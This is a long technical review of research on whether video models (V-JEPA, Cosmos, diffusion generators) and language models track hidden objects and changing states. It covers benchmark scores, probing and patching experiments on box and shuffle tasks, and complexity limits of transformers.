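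V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. IntPhys and GRASP use simulated clips, which IntPhys arranges in tightly matched pairs, and InfLevel-lab uses real film. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video, also did little better. Their results are less directly comparable because they don't predict video and had to name the impossible clip in words.

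The table gives the average accuracy of five smaller V-JEPA networks on each property, with the average for 20 untrained networks in brackets.

| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 86% (51%) | 71% (54%) | 72% (53%) |
| Continuity: objects do not jump | 86% (51%) | 65% (55%) | – |
| Constant shape | 84% (52%) | – | – |
| Support | – | 98% (58%) | – |
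| Gravity | – | 75% (55%) | no significant gain |
| Inertia | – | 62% (54%) | – |
| Solidity | – | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Constant colour, collisions | – | no significant gain | – |

The failures on InfLevel-lab happen because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. The videos first show, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and only later show an object being dropped into it. By then, the first part is no longer in the model's input.

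The ability did not depend much on the details of training. A network trained on only 128 hours of different videos scored over 70% on each IntPhys property, and masking random patches instead of blocks lowered the score by about five points. Garrido and colleagues attributed the ability to predicting learned features. A later result weakens this conclusion. Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that predicts the next token of compressed video, scored 85.4% on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2%. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) quotes these figures from the team behind a newer benchmark.

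IntPhys also requires little memory. Each test window covered 16 frames, or about two seconds, and V-JEPA usually did best when it received only two frames and predicted the other 14. Garrido and colleagues suspected that it might fail to predict the return of a ball that appeared early in the window and then went out of sight. Hidden events were harder even within these short windows. When they compared unrelated clips instead of matched pairs, their largest network gave the possible clip the higher surprise 8% of the time if an object appeared or vanished in plain view, and 28% of the time if this happened behind a screen. People showed a similar pattern, with 18% and 30%.

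The newer benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (2025), uses more complex simulated scenes to test permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties. Most models scored at chance, while people were nearly perfect. The V-JEPA network trained on 128 hours of video had done well on the original IntPhys, but it scored 54% on IntPhys 2 in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025).

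### Reading the guess about the hidden region

Surprise is averaged over the whole picture, so it does not show what a network predicted at the spot where the object went out of sight. Xie and Alanwar measured this directly in V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. They rendered clips of a ball moving along a straight path while rectangles drifted above it. Halfway through, the ball either continued or vanished. From then on, they withheld the strip of picture along the ball's path from the encoder, so its input was identical in both versions.

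The predictor then filled in the missing features. Xie and Alanwar compared its guess with the encoder's features for two versions of the full clip, one with the ball and one without. If the guess was closer to the version with the ball, they counted the ball as present. The table shows how often this happened in 60 scenes for ViT-H, the middle of V-JEPA 2's three sizes.

| Test | At once | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | After 1.07 s |
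|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving ball, if the guess copies the last visible features | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| No ball drawn at any time | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Moving ball, after extra training with new masks | 100% | 95% | 95% | 57% |
| Stationary ball, after the same training | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The other two sizes also lost the moving ball after one step of 0.27 seconds. A stationary ball requires no extrapolation, yet from 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H kept it in only 41% of scenes on average. The other sizes kept it in 13% and 16%. Repeating the last visible features would have kept it in 97% or more.

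These percentages exaggerate how completely the ball disappears, because a small change in the guess can switch it from ball to no ball. A finer measure places the guess on a line from 0, the features without the ball, to 1, the features with it. After 0.53 seconds, the guess for a moving ball was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. After 2.93 seconds, it was still at 0.33. Some trace of the ball therefore survives, but the guess is closer to empty background than to a ball.

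The encoder keeps information about a hidden object that the predictor doesn't use. In another test, an opaque box closed over the ball and carried it along. For the full 3.5 seconds tested, a linear probe on the encoder's features for the box could tell with 91% to 100% accuracy whether it held a ball. When the box opened, the same kind of probe found a ball in the predictor's guess in 2% of scenes after a delay of 0.53 seconds and in none after longer delays. Similarly, a probe could read a position from the taxi network trained on shortest routes, though the network made little use of it.

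However, the encoder processes all the frames in its window together, so its features for the closed box can draw on earlier frames in which the ball was visible. Its score therefore does not show lasting memory. The score also depends on the scenes being simple. When Xie and Alanwar inserted a coin into film of a real hand, a probe detected it with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% once the hand closed, where guessing would score 50%.

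Xie and Alanwar hypothesise that the predictor loses the ball because it can more easily fill the hidden strip by extending the background from neighbouring patches of the same frame, since most of the picture around the strip stays visible in the main test. When they let the ball reappear at the end of the clip, the prediction changed noticeably only in the step right next to its return. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, roughly as in V-JEPA 2's original training, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two model sizes still lost it at once.

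### Predicting pixels or video tokens

Xie and Alanwar adapted the test to two models with other prediction objectives. VideoMAE, an earlier version of the pixel model in Garrido and colleagues' comparison, kept almost nothing of the hidden balls. Its larger version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, but smaller balls disappeared from its reconstructions sooner or never appeared in them.

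Cosmos receives only past frames, so it cannot use present or future frames to fill a gap. Xie and Alanwar hid a ball in a box, opened the box later and compared the probabilities Cosmos gave to the tokens for a ball inside and for an empty box. Cosmos gives a ball a low probability in general, so they compared each result with a control scene in which a similar ball left the frame just as the box closed.

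When the box stayed still, showing Cosmos the ball going in raised the ball's relative probability in 97% of scenes after 1.07 seconds and in 87% after 2.13 seconds. When the box moved, the figures were 53% and 23%, so there was no sign that Cosmos had kept track of the ball inside. A weaker control, a box that had never held a ball, would have hidden this failure. By that comparison, Cosmos also seemed to track the ball in the moving box in at least 90% of scenes. It had apparently raised the probability of a ball somewhere in the scene without linking it to the box.

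Neither V-JEPA 2 nor Cosmos tracked an object inside a moving container. The comparison between them is weaker evidence about the effects of their training objectives, because the models also differ in training data and design, and Cosmos ran on smaller images than those it was trained on.

### What masks, data and boxes change

A model trained to predict features need not lose the ball as V-JEPA 2 does. Xie and Alanwar trained the ViT-H predictor further on natural video, often with masks that start partway through a clip and hide a region until the end. The last two rows of the table above show the results. But the network had mostly learned that hidden objects stay put. After 0.8 seconds, its prediction for a moving ball was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible in 77% of scenes, and to one that had kept moving in 18%.

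When the smallest V-JEPA 2 was instead trained further with the original kind of mask, it kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, depending on the run and the videos, but lost a stationary one in most scenes. Models trained on artificial clips in which objects move steadily kept a moving ball for 1.3 to 1.6 seconds with all three kinds of mask tested. What a network retains therefore depends on both the masks and the training data. Further training with the original masks helped when the original training had not, but the two differed in several other ways, so the reason remains unclear.

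The most striking change came from training the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial clips of balls entering boxes. Before this training, its guess included the ball in 5% of scenes when a moving box opened after half a second. Afterwards, its guess included the ball in every scene, even after 2.93 seconds, and it still predicted an empty box when no ball had ever been inside. The perfect score is less impressive because the training and test clips came from the same renderer, but the score was still 85% to 97% with natural video in the background. The training seems to have taught the network to assume rigidly that the ball is still there, more than to track it carefully. When Xie and Alanwar showed the network an empty strip at the end of a clip, its guess for the earlier frames still contained the ball in most scenes for 1.6 seconds.

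The same training raised ViT-H's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the improvement came from better tracking of hidden objects, Xie and Alanwar repeated the training without the container task, and then changed how the objects moved.

| Extra training | Ball found in a closed box | Moving ball kept after 1.07 s | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at most 17% | 3% | 84.2% |
| Balls entering boxes | 100% | – | 93.3% |
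| Moving objects, no container task | at most 30% | 88% | 94.3% |
| Nothing moves | at most 30% | 18% | 93.8% |
| Every object jumps to a random place in each frame | at most 30% | 58% | 88.7% |

Networks that could not keep track of a ball in a box improved as much on IntPhys as the one that could. Training on clips in which no object stayed in place from one frame to the next produced almost half of the largest gain, probably by making the network more familiar with rendered scenes. The networks' ranking also changed with the scoring rule. After training on video of real hands, the network could distinguish a hand holding a coin from one whose coin had been taken away, though only a few clips were available for testing. Its IntPhys score, however, fell to about 29%, well below chance.

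The random-jump clips could not teach a network to carry an object forward, yet the network trained on them kept the moving ball in 58% of scenes. As Xie and Alanwar acknowledge, their test therefore cannot distinguish learned persistence from simple adaptation to the renderer, at least after training on similar clips. This is less of a concern for the original V-JEPA 2, which had no such training.

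Garrido and colleagues' scores still show that V-JEPA's errors distinguish possible from impossible events in short, simple clips. But a high score, or a higher score after a change in training, is no longer good evidence that a network keeps a record of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar have not explained the published scores, because they tested a later model and their version of Garrido and colleagues' scoring rule gave ViT-H 70%, far below the published results.

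The two sets of results may be partly compatible. IntPhys requires predicting whole future frames, so the predictor sees nothing from the moment it is predicting and has to rely on the past. ViT-H was the only size that kept the moving ball when Xie and Alanwar hid most of the surroundings, and the only one with a high IntPhys score in their tests (84.2%, against 61.4% and 54.2%). V-JEPA 2 may keep track of an object when it has no other basis for its prediction, and ignore the object when the visible surroundings make prediction easier, though three networks are too few to establish this.

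### Physics inside video generators

Most video generators are diffusion models, which generate a clip by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They denoise all the frames together, and attention lets each frame use information from later frames as well as earlier ones. This is closer to masked prediction than to next-frame prediction, so a quantity found in the activations for one frame may depend on later frames rather than being predicted only from earlier ones.

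In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three diffusion models backwards, from finished clip to noise, on possible and impossible clips from IntPhys and InfLevel, and recorded the models' activations. Linear probes then classified single clips as possible or impossible. The best model, a version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 81%, compared with 71% for the smallest V-JEPA 2 with the same kind of probe. A probe on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input scored 50%, so the transformer's processing must have contributed to the higher score. An untrained transformer would be a stricter baseline. In separate clips of a thrown ball, probes recovered its starting position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88.

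*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) decoded speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity from three larger diffusion models. Gravity is a useful test because no single picture of a flying ball reveals it. A linear probe recovered gravity with an $R^2$ of only 0.07 to 0.12 from the compressed video for one moment, but 0.41 to 0.81 from the models' activations for the same moment, so the models had combined information across frames. They stored the result mainly at the ball. A probe on the 1% to 2% of tokens around the ball did better than a probe on the average over the whole clip.

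In the collision clips, the activations for frames before two balls collided contained a good deal of information about a ball's speed after the collision. In a next-frame predictor, this would mean the network had predicted the result, but a diffusion model may have drawn that information from the later frames.

Kneifl and colleagues also tested whether the models use one of these quantities. They chose random starting points from which a model would generate a ball rolling left, then pushed the activations in the direction their probe associated with rolling right. In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than asking for a rightward roll in the text prompt did. The prompt worked in 30%, 4% and 2% of cases. Pushing towards "left" never reversed the ball. They could not steer other quantities this way. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time. The layers where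 this made the output least plausible were mostly not those where their probes worked best.

These models still generate videos that break the laws of physics, which led Esmati and colleagues to suggest that they "know more than they show". The evidence is indirect, because both teams decoded physical quantities while the models processed existing clips, not while they generated faulty ones. A model might encode a ball's speed in a clip it is given and still generate a clip in which a ball moves at an implausible speed. Kneifl and colleagues add that their probes recover states, such as speed, but do not test whether the model applies the law connecting one state to the next.

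### Behind tunnels, under cups and off screen

Generated videos directly test object permanence, since a hidden object has to reappear in the right place. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 video models the first half of simulated clips and had people compare the results. In one clip, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash's video showed four at the exit. In another, three cups stood on a turntable with a ball under the front one. Seedance 2.5's video correctly showed the table turning halfway round, but then the cup now at the front was lifted instead of the one with the ball.

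Targeted training helped here too. Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos on 1.5 million artificial clips, and the model came third overall and first among those that directly continue a clip. It ranked first on scenes where a screen passes in front of stationary objects, but eighth on collisions. Its training clips came from the same 150 scene types as the test, so its ranking is not evidence that it learned object permanence in general.

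Interactive generators, which produce new frames as a user moves through a scene, have a harder task. When the user turns away and back, the scene should still be there, and anything that was moving or changing should have continued in the meantime. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) tested 12 such models, including Google's Genie 3. One model scored 79.81 on how closely a revisited scene matched its first appearance, but 23.64 on turning the camera as instructed. Another scored 24.78 on the match and 95.55 on turning. A model that barely turns the camera has less to remember, so a high score for matching the scene can be misleading by itself.

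Almost all of the models were weak at continuing a change that had already begun. *LiveWorld* (2026) describes the typical error, in which parts of the scene that go out of view freeze as they were last seen. V-JEPA 2 made a similar mistake after training with masks that start partway through a clip. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, found that models also had trouble continuing processes such as pouring water or melting ice when an obstacle, darkness or a turn of the camera hid them. Larger models are not necessarily better. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), Wan scored 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 with 14 billion on the state of things that came back into view.

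One explanation is that training on pixels rewards plausible frames without explicitly requiring a lasting state behind them, as *Programmable World Model* (2026) points out. Good image quality does not guarantee memory either. In *MemoBench* (2026), FantasyWorld produced better-looking frames than LingBot-World but was much worse at recalling objects that had left the view. Some developers therefore add a separate memory. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) retrieves earlier frames that match the current camera position, which helps a revisited place look the same, but old frames cannot show what has changed since.

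Measurements of these failures are still rough. *World Observer* (2026) notes that several of the benchmarks use a vision-language model to rate whether an object's return looks natural, which cannot verify where the object should have gone. The scores also do not give a time limit in seconds. The closest figures, from Xie and Alanwar, range from a fraction of a second to about two seconds, but they come from non-interactive models.

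### Whether video alone is enough

Infants need far less visual input than these models receive to learn to expect hidden objects to persist. Su and colleagues asked whether the kind of video explains the difference. They trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on the *IntPhys 2* benchmark, which is chance. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. They concluded that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and suggested that children also learn by connecting what they see with their own movements. Garrido and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for V-JEPA's poor results on collisions.

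The experiment gives this view only limited support. Every model scores close to chance, so the benchmark cannot show whether one kind of video is better than another. The recordings also cover only a small part of what a child sees, and V-JEPA learns from clips a few seconds long, so its short memory could explain the poor results. Xie and Alanwar's box training shows that video alone, without actions or touch, can teach a network to keep track of a ball in a container. But after that training, ViT-H still scored between 51% and 54% on *IntPhys 2*, about the same as before.

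## Boxes and their contents: how language models follow changes in a text

A reader of a story often has to work out where things are. If Mary picks up a ball and walks into the kitchen, the ball is now in the kitchen, although no sentence states this. Researchers usually test whether language models can follow such changes with a task about boxes. A prompt describes seven boxes, with perhaps a coin in Box 0, a pear in Box 1, a lamp and a cup in Box 2, and one object in each of the others. Then come the changes:

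"Put the spoon into Box 1. Remove the lamp from Box 2. Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1."

The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the pear, the spoon and the coin, in any order. The hidden world state is the contents of all seven boxes after the last change. A model could update a record of all the boxes after every sentence, or it could collect the information relevant to Box 1 only when it reaches the end of the prompt.

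### Beakers, boxes and code

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for a record of this kind in BART and T5, two models that learn by restoring corrupted text. They trained the models further on descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe predicted each beaker's current contents from the activations at the words that first described it. These words come before the instructions, but their activations can reflect the instructions because BART and T5 process the whole input together. The probe's predictions were correct for about 75% of beakers.

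Most of that score requires no tracking. An instruction affects at most two beakers, so assuming that nothing had changed was right 62.7% of the time. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, set aside those cases and also beakers that ended up empty, because an instruction to drain a beaker is enough to show that it is empty. On the remaining 12.4% of cases, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

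Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They took two texts, one that ended by draining the first beaker and one that ended by draining the second, and copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first. If a model now treated both beakers as empty, its next instruction should use neither. This happened 58% of the time for BART and 75% for T5, compared with 20% and 38% before the edit. The models therefore use the information they encode at a beaker's description. But a simple mark for "drained" could produce this result, so it doesn't show that the models can combine several changes.

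Kim and Schuster designed the box task so that no single word would give away the answer. They applied up to 12 random changes and counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the right objects. Among the models they tested without further training, which included the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, only the GPT-3.5 series could follow the changes. Kim and Schuster suspected that the difference came from GPT-3.5's training on computer code, where predicting a later line often depends on the current value of a variable.

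*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this idea by comparing base models with versions that developers had trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It helped two other small models only slightly, and extra training on mathematics did not consistently help. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with post-training, correctly gave the contents of 64.9% of the boxes that had changed at least once. An average over all boxes would be misleading because unchanged boxes are much easier. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama, for example, scored 98% on unchanged boxes and 4% on the rest.

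### One box at a time

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated how models produce their answers. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a base model with extra training on code, and repeated some tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the", just before the model outputs an object's name. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. Another predicted only whether each object was in the queried box.

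On objects that the prompt had mentioned, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12, while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts once the query identifies the box, rather than keeping the contents of all seven boxes up to date.

The contrast between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference. An object can be in only one of the seven boxes, so a probe that always predicted "not in this box" would score about 0.86. A better measure is how well the probes detected the objects in the queried box. They found 63% of them, and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there. Picking mentioned objects at random would be right at most about one time in seven. So the contents of the queried box can be read at this point, though far from perfectly.

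Probes for that box's earlier contents did best in about the same layers as probes for its final contents, which suggests that the model combines the changes to the box in parallel. If it processed them one after another as the final token passed through the layers, probes for the earlier contents should have done best in earlier layers.

One weakness of these experiments is that CodeLlama-13B is bad at the task. With the prompts used for probing, it listed the exact contents of at most 29% of changed boxes, even when Tang and colleagues left out empty ones. Perhaps the probes found no record of all the boxes because the model was hardly tracking them. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern and did better, getting 26% to 56% of changed boxes right. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 91% after one change and 57% after seven, but the probing prompts did not include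 them.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave four Gemma and Llama models simpler prompts about three boxes, in which a sentence swapped the contents of two. The models had mastered this task, and Gemma-2-9B always ranked the correct object first among the candidates. Information about the object reached the answer directly from the place where the prompt first mentioned it. If the model had updated its record at the swap, that information should have come through the updated box. The swap sentence supplied only which boxes had traded contents, and the model applied the trade when the question came. A set of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads was enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

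### How the model finds what someone put in a box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper on boxes whose contents never change, had already traced how a model looks up an object. Tang and colleagues found that "put" works in much the same way. For "Put the spoon into Box 1", four groups of attention heads act in turn:

1. In early layers, heads at the "1" in this sentence pick up the spoon's position in the order of objects.
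2. In middle layers, heads at the "1" in "Box 1 contains the" find the earlier "1" and copy the position from it.
3. Other middle-layer heads copy the position from there to the final "the".
4. In later layers, heads at "the" use the position to find the word "spoon" and raise its probability.

The model thus passes along something like an address and retrieves the object only at the end. To test this, Tang and colleagues took a prompt in which the queried box held an apple and a photo. They replaced the middle-layer activations at "the" with those from a second prompt, where the right answers were at different positions. The model's answers shifted to a jade and a map, which were at those positions in the first prompt but in the wrong boxes. If the activations had carried the objects themselves, the answers would have come from the second prompt.

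Mostly different heads handle the first two steps for objects in the opening description and objects added later, but many of the same heads handle the last two steps for both. CodeLlama-13B often failed to combine the two kinds of object. In prompts with a single "put", the first object it named was right 91% of the time, but its whole answer was right only 19% of the time, because it tended to list either the original objects or the new one, but not both.

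### A removal tag that ignores the box

Removal is harder to study because its effect is that the model does *not* name something. Tang and colleagues trained a probe to classify each pairing of an object and a box as absent, present or removed. In "Remove the lamp from Box 2", the probe could detect the removal at both "lamp" and "2". They then erased this signal at one of the two words. Erasing it at "lamp" made the model name the lamp again, but erasing it at "2" had no effect. The model therefore relies on a tag attached to the lamp alone, which makes "lamp" a less likely answer for every box.

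In the standard task this does no harm, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues worked out three situations in which the tag should cause errors and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the tag corrected the omission.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Brought back, CodeLlama-13B | Brought back, Llama-3.1-70B |
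|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0, then ask about Box 3. | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the one in Box 0, then ask about Box 3. | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, put it in Box 0, then ask about Box 0. | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pills are the cleanest test, because the instruction about the hat is impossible to follow, and a person might assume that the writer had confused the box numbers and that the hat was gone. The error rates should also be compared with how often the models leave out an object that nobody has removed, since CodeLlama-13B often gives incomplete lists. The repair provides part of this check, because erasing the tag restored the object in most of the hat and pill failures, although these figures come from whichever layer worked best.

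The repair worked less well for the peach, probably because the model also has to work out that the "put" came after the "remove". Llama-3.1-70B made this mistake in only about three of 300 prompts, so it must have some way of taking order into account. The tag does not seem to come from training on code, since Tang and colleagues also saw signs of it in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which they list as pretrained without code.

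### Whether the record could be somewhere else

Attention gives the model access to every position before the final "the", so a record of all the boxes could exist at an earlier position or be spread across many. Tang and colleagues probed the other words of the question and the full stop before it, and the probes did worse there. They also probed the box number in each instruction for what that box contained at that point. In CodeLlama-13B these probes found 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 51% and 15%. Removal tags also did not build up from one instruction to the next. A probe for all the earlier tags at a later box number did little better than chance.

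These checks make a running record less likely but do not rule it out. For the box numbers, Tang and colleagues probed only the last layer for contents, which mainly serves to predict the next token, usually a full stop here. The removal tags were clearest around layers 5 to 10, so a record of the contents might also be easier to find there.

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much information about a story can be recovered by combining activations from many positions. The study uses Qwen2.5-7B and stories about people who carry objects between rooms. A linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence located only 42.0% of objects correctly. Liu then built a decoder that uses each sentence's activations to estimate changes in where people are and who holds each object. The decoder carries everything else forward and places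 each object with its holder. It located 98.1% of objects correctly, and a version that used only the story so far located 97.3%.

The decoder can reconstruct the whole state from the activations taken together, but it does the tracking itself. It only needs the activations to encode what each sentence changed, which the sentence more or less states. The same decoder would probably do almost as well with the words of each sentence and no language model. The result therefore fits a model that stores a list of changes just as well as one that stores the current state.

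### What counts as tracking

A model that always collected the right facts would give the same answers as one that kept a running record, so it would also pass a coherence test. By the definition of a world model used here, CodeLlama-13B has at most a model of one box at a time, which it builds when asked about that box. A complete belief state would have to cover every box that a later sentence might mention.

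The difference between the two methods matters when facts are hard to collect. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't need to update as they go because every instruction in the prompts names the object it affects. An instruction such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5" does not name any object. To answer a question about Box 5, the model has to work out what was in Box 2 when the move happened, which may depend on an earlier move from Box 6. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses long sequences of such moves because they are harder for standard transformers. Fine-tuned networks can learn to process long chains of changes step by step, so the transformer's design doesn't prevent this.

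### Everyday stories and larger models

The box task may also underestimate what models can do with ordinary text. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, point out that most people would need pen and paper for it. They wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room and tested 48 people and language models on them. People chose the continuation that matched the object's location 79% of the time. In the Pythia family of base models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no mistakes, even in the most complicated stories.

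Replacing the objects with invented words such as "wawed" changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not just guessing that keys tend to be in drawers. In the OLMo 2 family, post-training improved answers to open questions by up to 52 points but did not improve the choice between continuations. This suggests that the ability comes from pretraining. It is unclear whether models need to train on code to acquire it, because the training data for both families include some code.

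These stories make tracking easy, however. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence that mentions an object also gives its final place, so a model only has to look up that sentence. In the simplest examples, the wrong continuation also names a place not mentioned in the story, which could make it less likely for reasons unrelated to tracking. We would expect high scores from models that collect facts when asked, so the scores are no evidence that models keep a running record.

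### Encoded but not used

In the box tasks, the models find facts when they need them instead of preparing them in advance. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned unrelated words such as "toy" and "ink" to the squares of a hidden grid, or to points on a line, and gave models a long list in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. After enough words, the models' activations reflected the layout, and words close together on the grid had similar activations.

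Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B reliably continued such a list with a valid neighbour. They did much worse when the list was in a user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, with a few formatting tokens in between. The activations reflected the layout about equally well in both cases. In a second task, examples after the list paired each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply this rule to a new word. Accuracy was around 40% on a four-by-four grid and poor in most other versions. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

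GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line but failed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". One possible reason is that the grid is partly a by-product of which words occur together, like the maps that simple word vectors form from place names. If each word's activations contain some information about the words just before it, which in these lists are mostly its neighbours on the grid, a map will appear even if the model never uses it as one. Averaging simple word vectors over the same stretches of the list would show how much of the map arises this way.

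## Shuffled objects: which networks can track a state through many steps

When each instruction names the object it moves, language models can often answer a question about one box by collecting the facts that mention it. This doesn't work in a shell game where the prompt says only which positions trade contents. Suppose balls A, B and C lie under three cups in a row. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B, A, C. Swapping 2 and 3 then gives B, C, A, and swapping 1 and 3 gives A, C, B. The order of the swaps also matters. Doing the second swap before the first would have given C, A, B after two steps instead of B, C, A.

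Of the six arrangements of three balls, three take an even number of swaps to reach and three take an odd number. This property, called *parity*, doesn't depend on the order of the swaps. Someone who only counted the three swaps would know that the result is ACB, BAC or CBA, and could guess right one time in three.

The standard test uses five objects, which have 120 possible arrangements, 60 even and 60 odd. Each step swaps two objects or moves several at once. The hidden world state is the current arrangement.

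### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

A recurrent network passes a memory from each step to the next, so it can apply the shuffles one at a time, however many there are. A transformer processes all positions in parallel through the same number of layers, whether the input lists ten shuffles or ten thousand.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why this probably rules out exact tracking. Earlier work proved that transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through sequences of every length. Most experts believe they differ, but nobody has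 proved it, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still treats it as an assumption.

The argument doesn't apply to three or four objects, because those problems break down into counting, which shallow circuits can do. For three objects, a network only needs to track parity and a second count that resets at three. With five objects, parity also splits off, but the 60 even arrangements do not break down any further. The wording of the task also matters. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's box task is not in the hard class as originally written, while a story in which people keep trading coins is.

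The theorem is about sequences of every length, so it implies little about any particular length. According to *T²MLR* (2026), the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn needs about $\log_2 N$ layers for $N$ shuffles, so doubling the length adds only one layer. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, and 32 would in principle be enough for four billion. When a large transformer fails on a few dozen shuffles, the reason is more likely that it has not learned such a solution than that it has too few layers.

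Experiments support this distinction. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on shuffles that produce only the 60 even arrangements, and labeled the correct arrangement after every step. A single-layer recurrent network handled sequences of every length tested. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, and so did S4 and Mamba, two recurrent designs simplified to make training faster. The transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences in another 60-state problem that shallow circuits can solve, so the theorem cannot explain all the difficulty.

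Transformers track state better when they can feed their results back in at the next token. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a network with this feedback at every token tracked five objects through 64 swaps with 100% accuracy. With feedback only once every four tokens, accuracy fell to about 20%, although the network still computed the parity of 64 bits correctly 99% of the time.

Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect. If a model writes down the arrangement after each swap, it can read that text on its next pass through the layers, so each pass has to apply only one swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers can track any system with a fixed number of states if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input. Written steps remove the limit on what a transformer can compute, but they don't guarantee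 that training will teach it to use them well. They also move the record of the state from the activations into the text. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps within TC⁰.

### A tree and a shortcut

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers (Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes) on sequences of 100 shuffles, again giving the correct arrangement as a label after every step. The models consistently learned one of two procedures.

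The first works like a tree. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single larger shuffle. In the shell game, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves whatever is in position 1 to position 3, position 2 to position 1, and position 3 to position 2. A network can work this out without knowing where any ball is. One layer can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of shuffles, the next can combine pairs of pairs, and so on. Write $C_k(t)$ for the combined effect of the $2^k$ shuffles that end at step $t$. Each new layer doubles the stretch it covers:

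$$C_{k+1}(t) = C_k(t-2^k)\,C_k(t),$$

with the earlier shuffles on the left. The network ends up with the correct arrangement at every position, but it never gets there by updating the previous arrangement.

In the second procedure, the network computes the parity first and then uses a tree for the rest. Attention heads in the early layers pick out the odd shuffles, and counting those gives the parity. In one three-object model that used this procedure, a head attended more to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model that used only the tree, the highest figure for any head was 3%.

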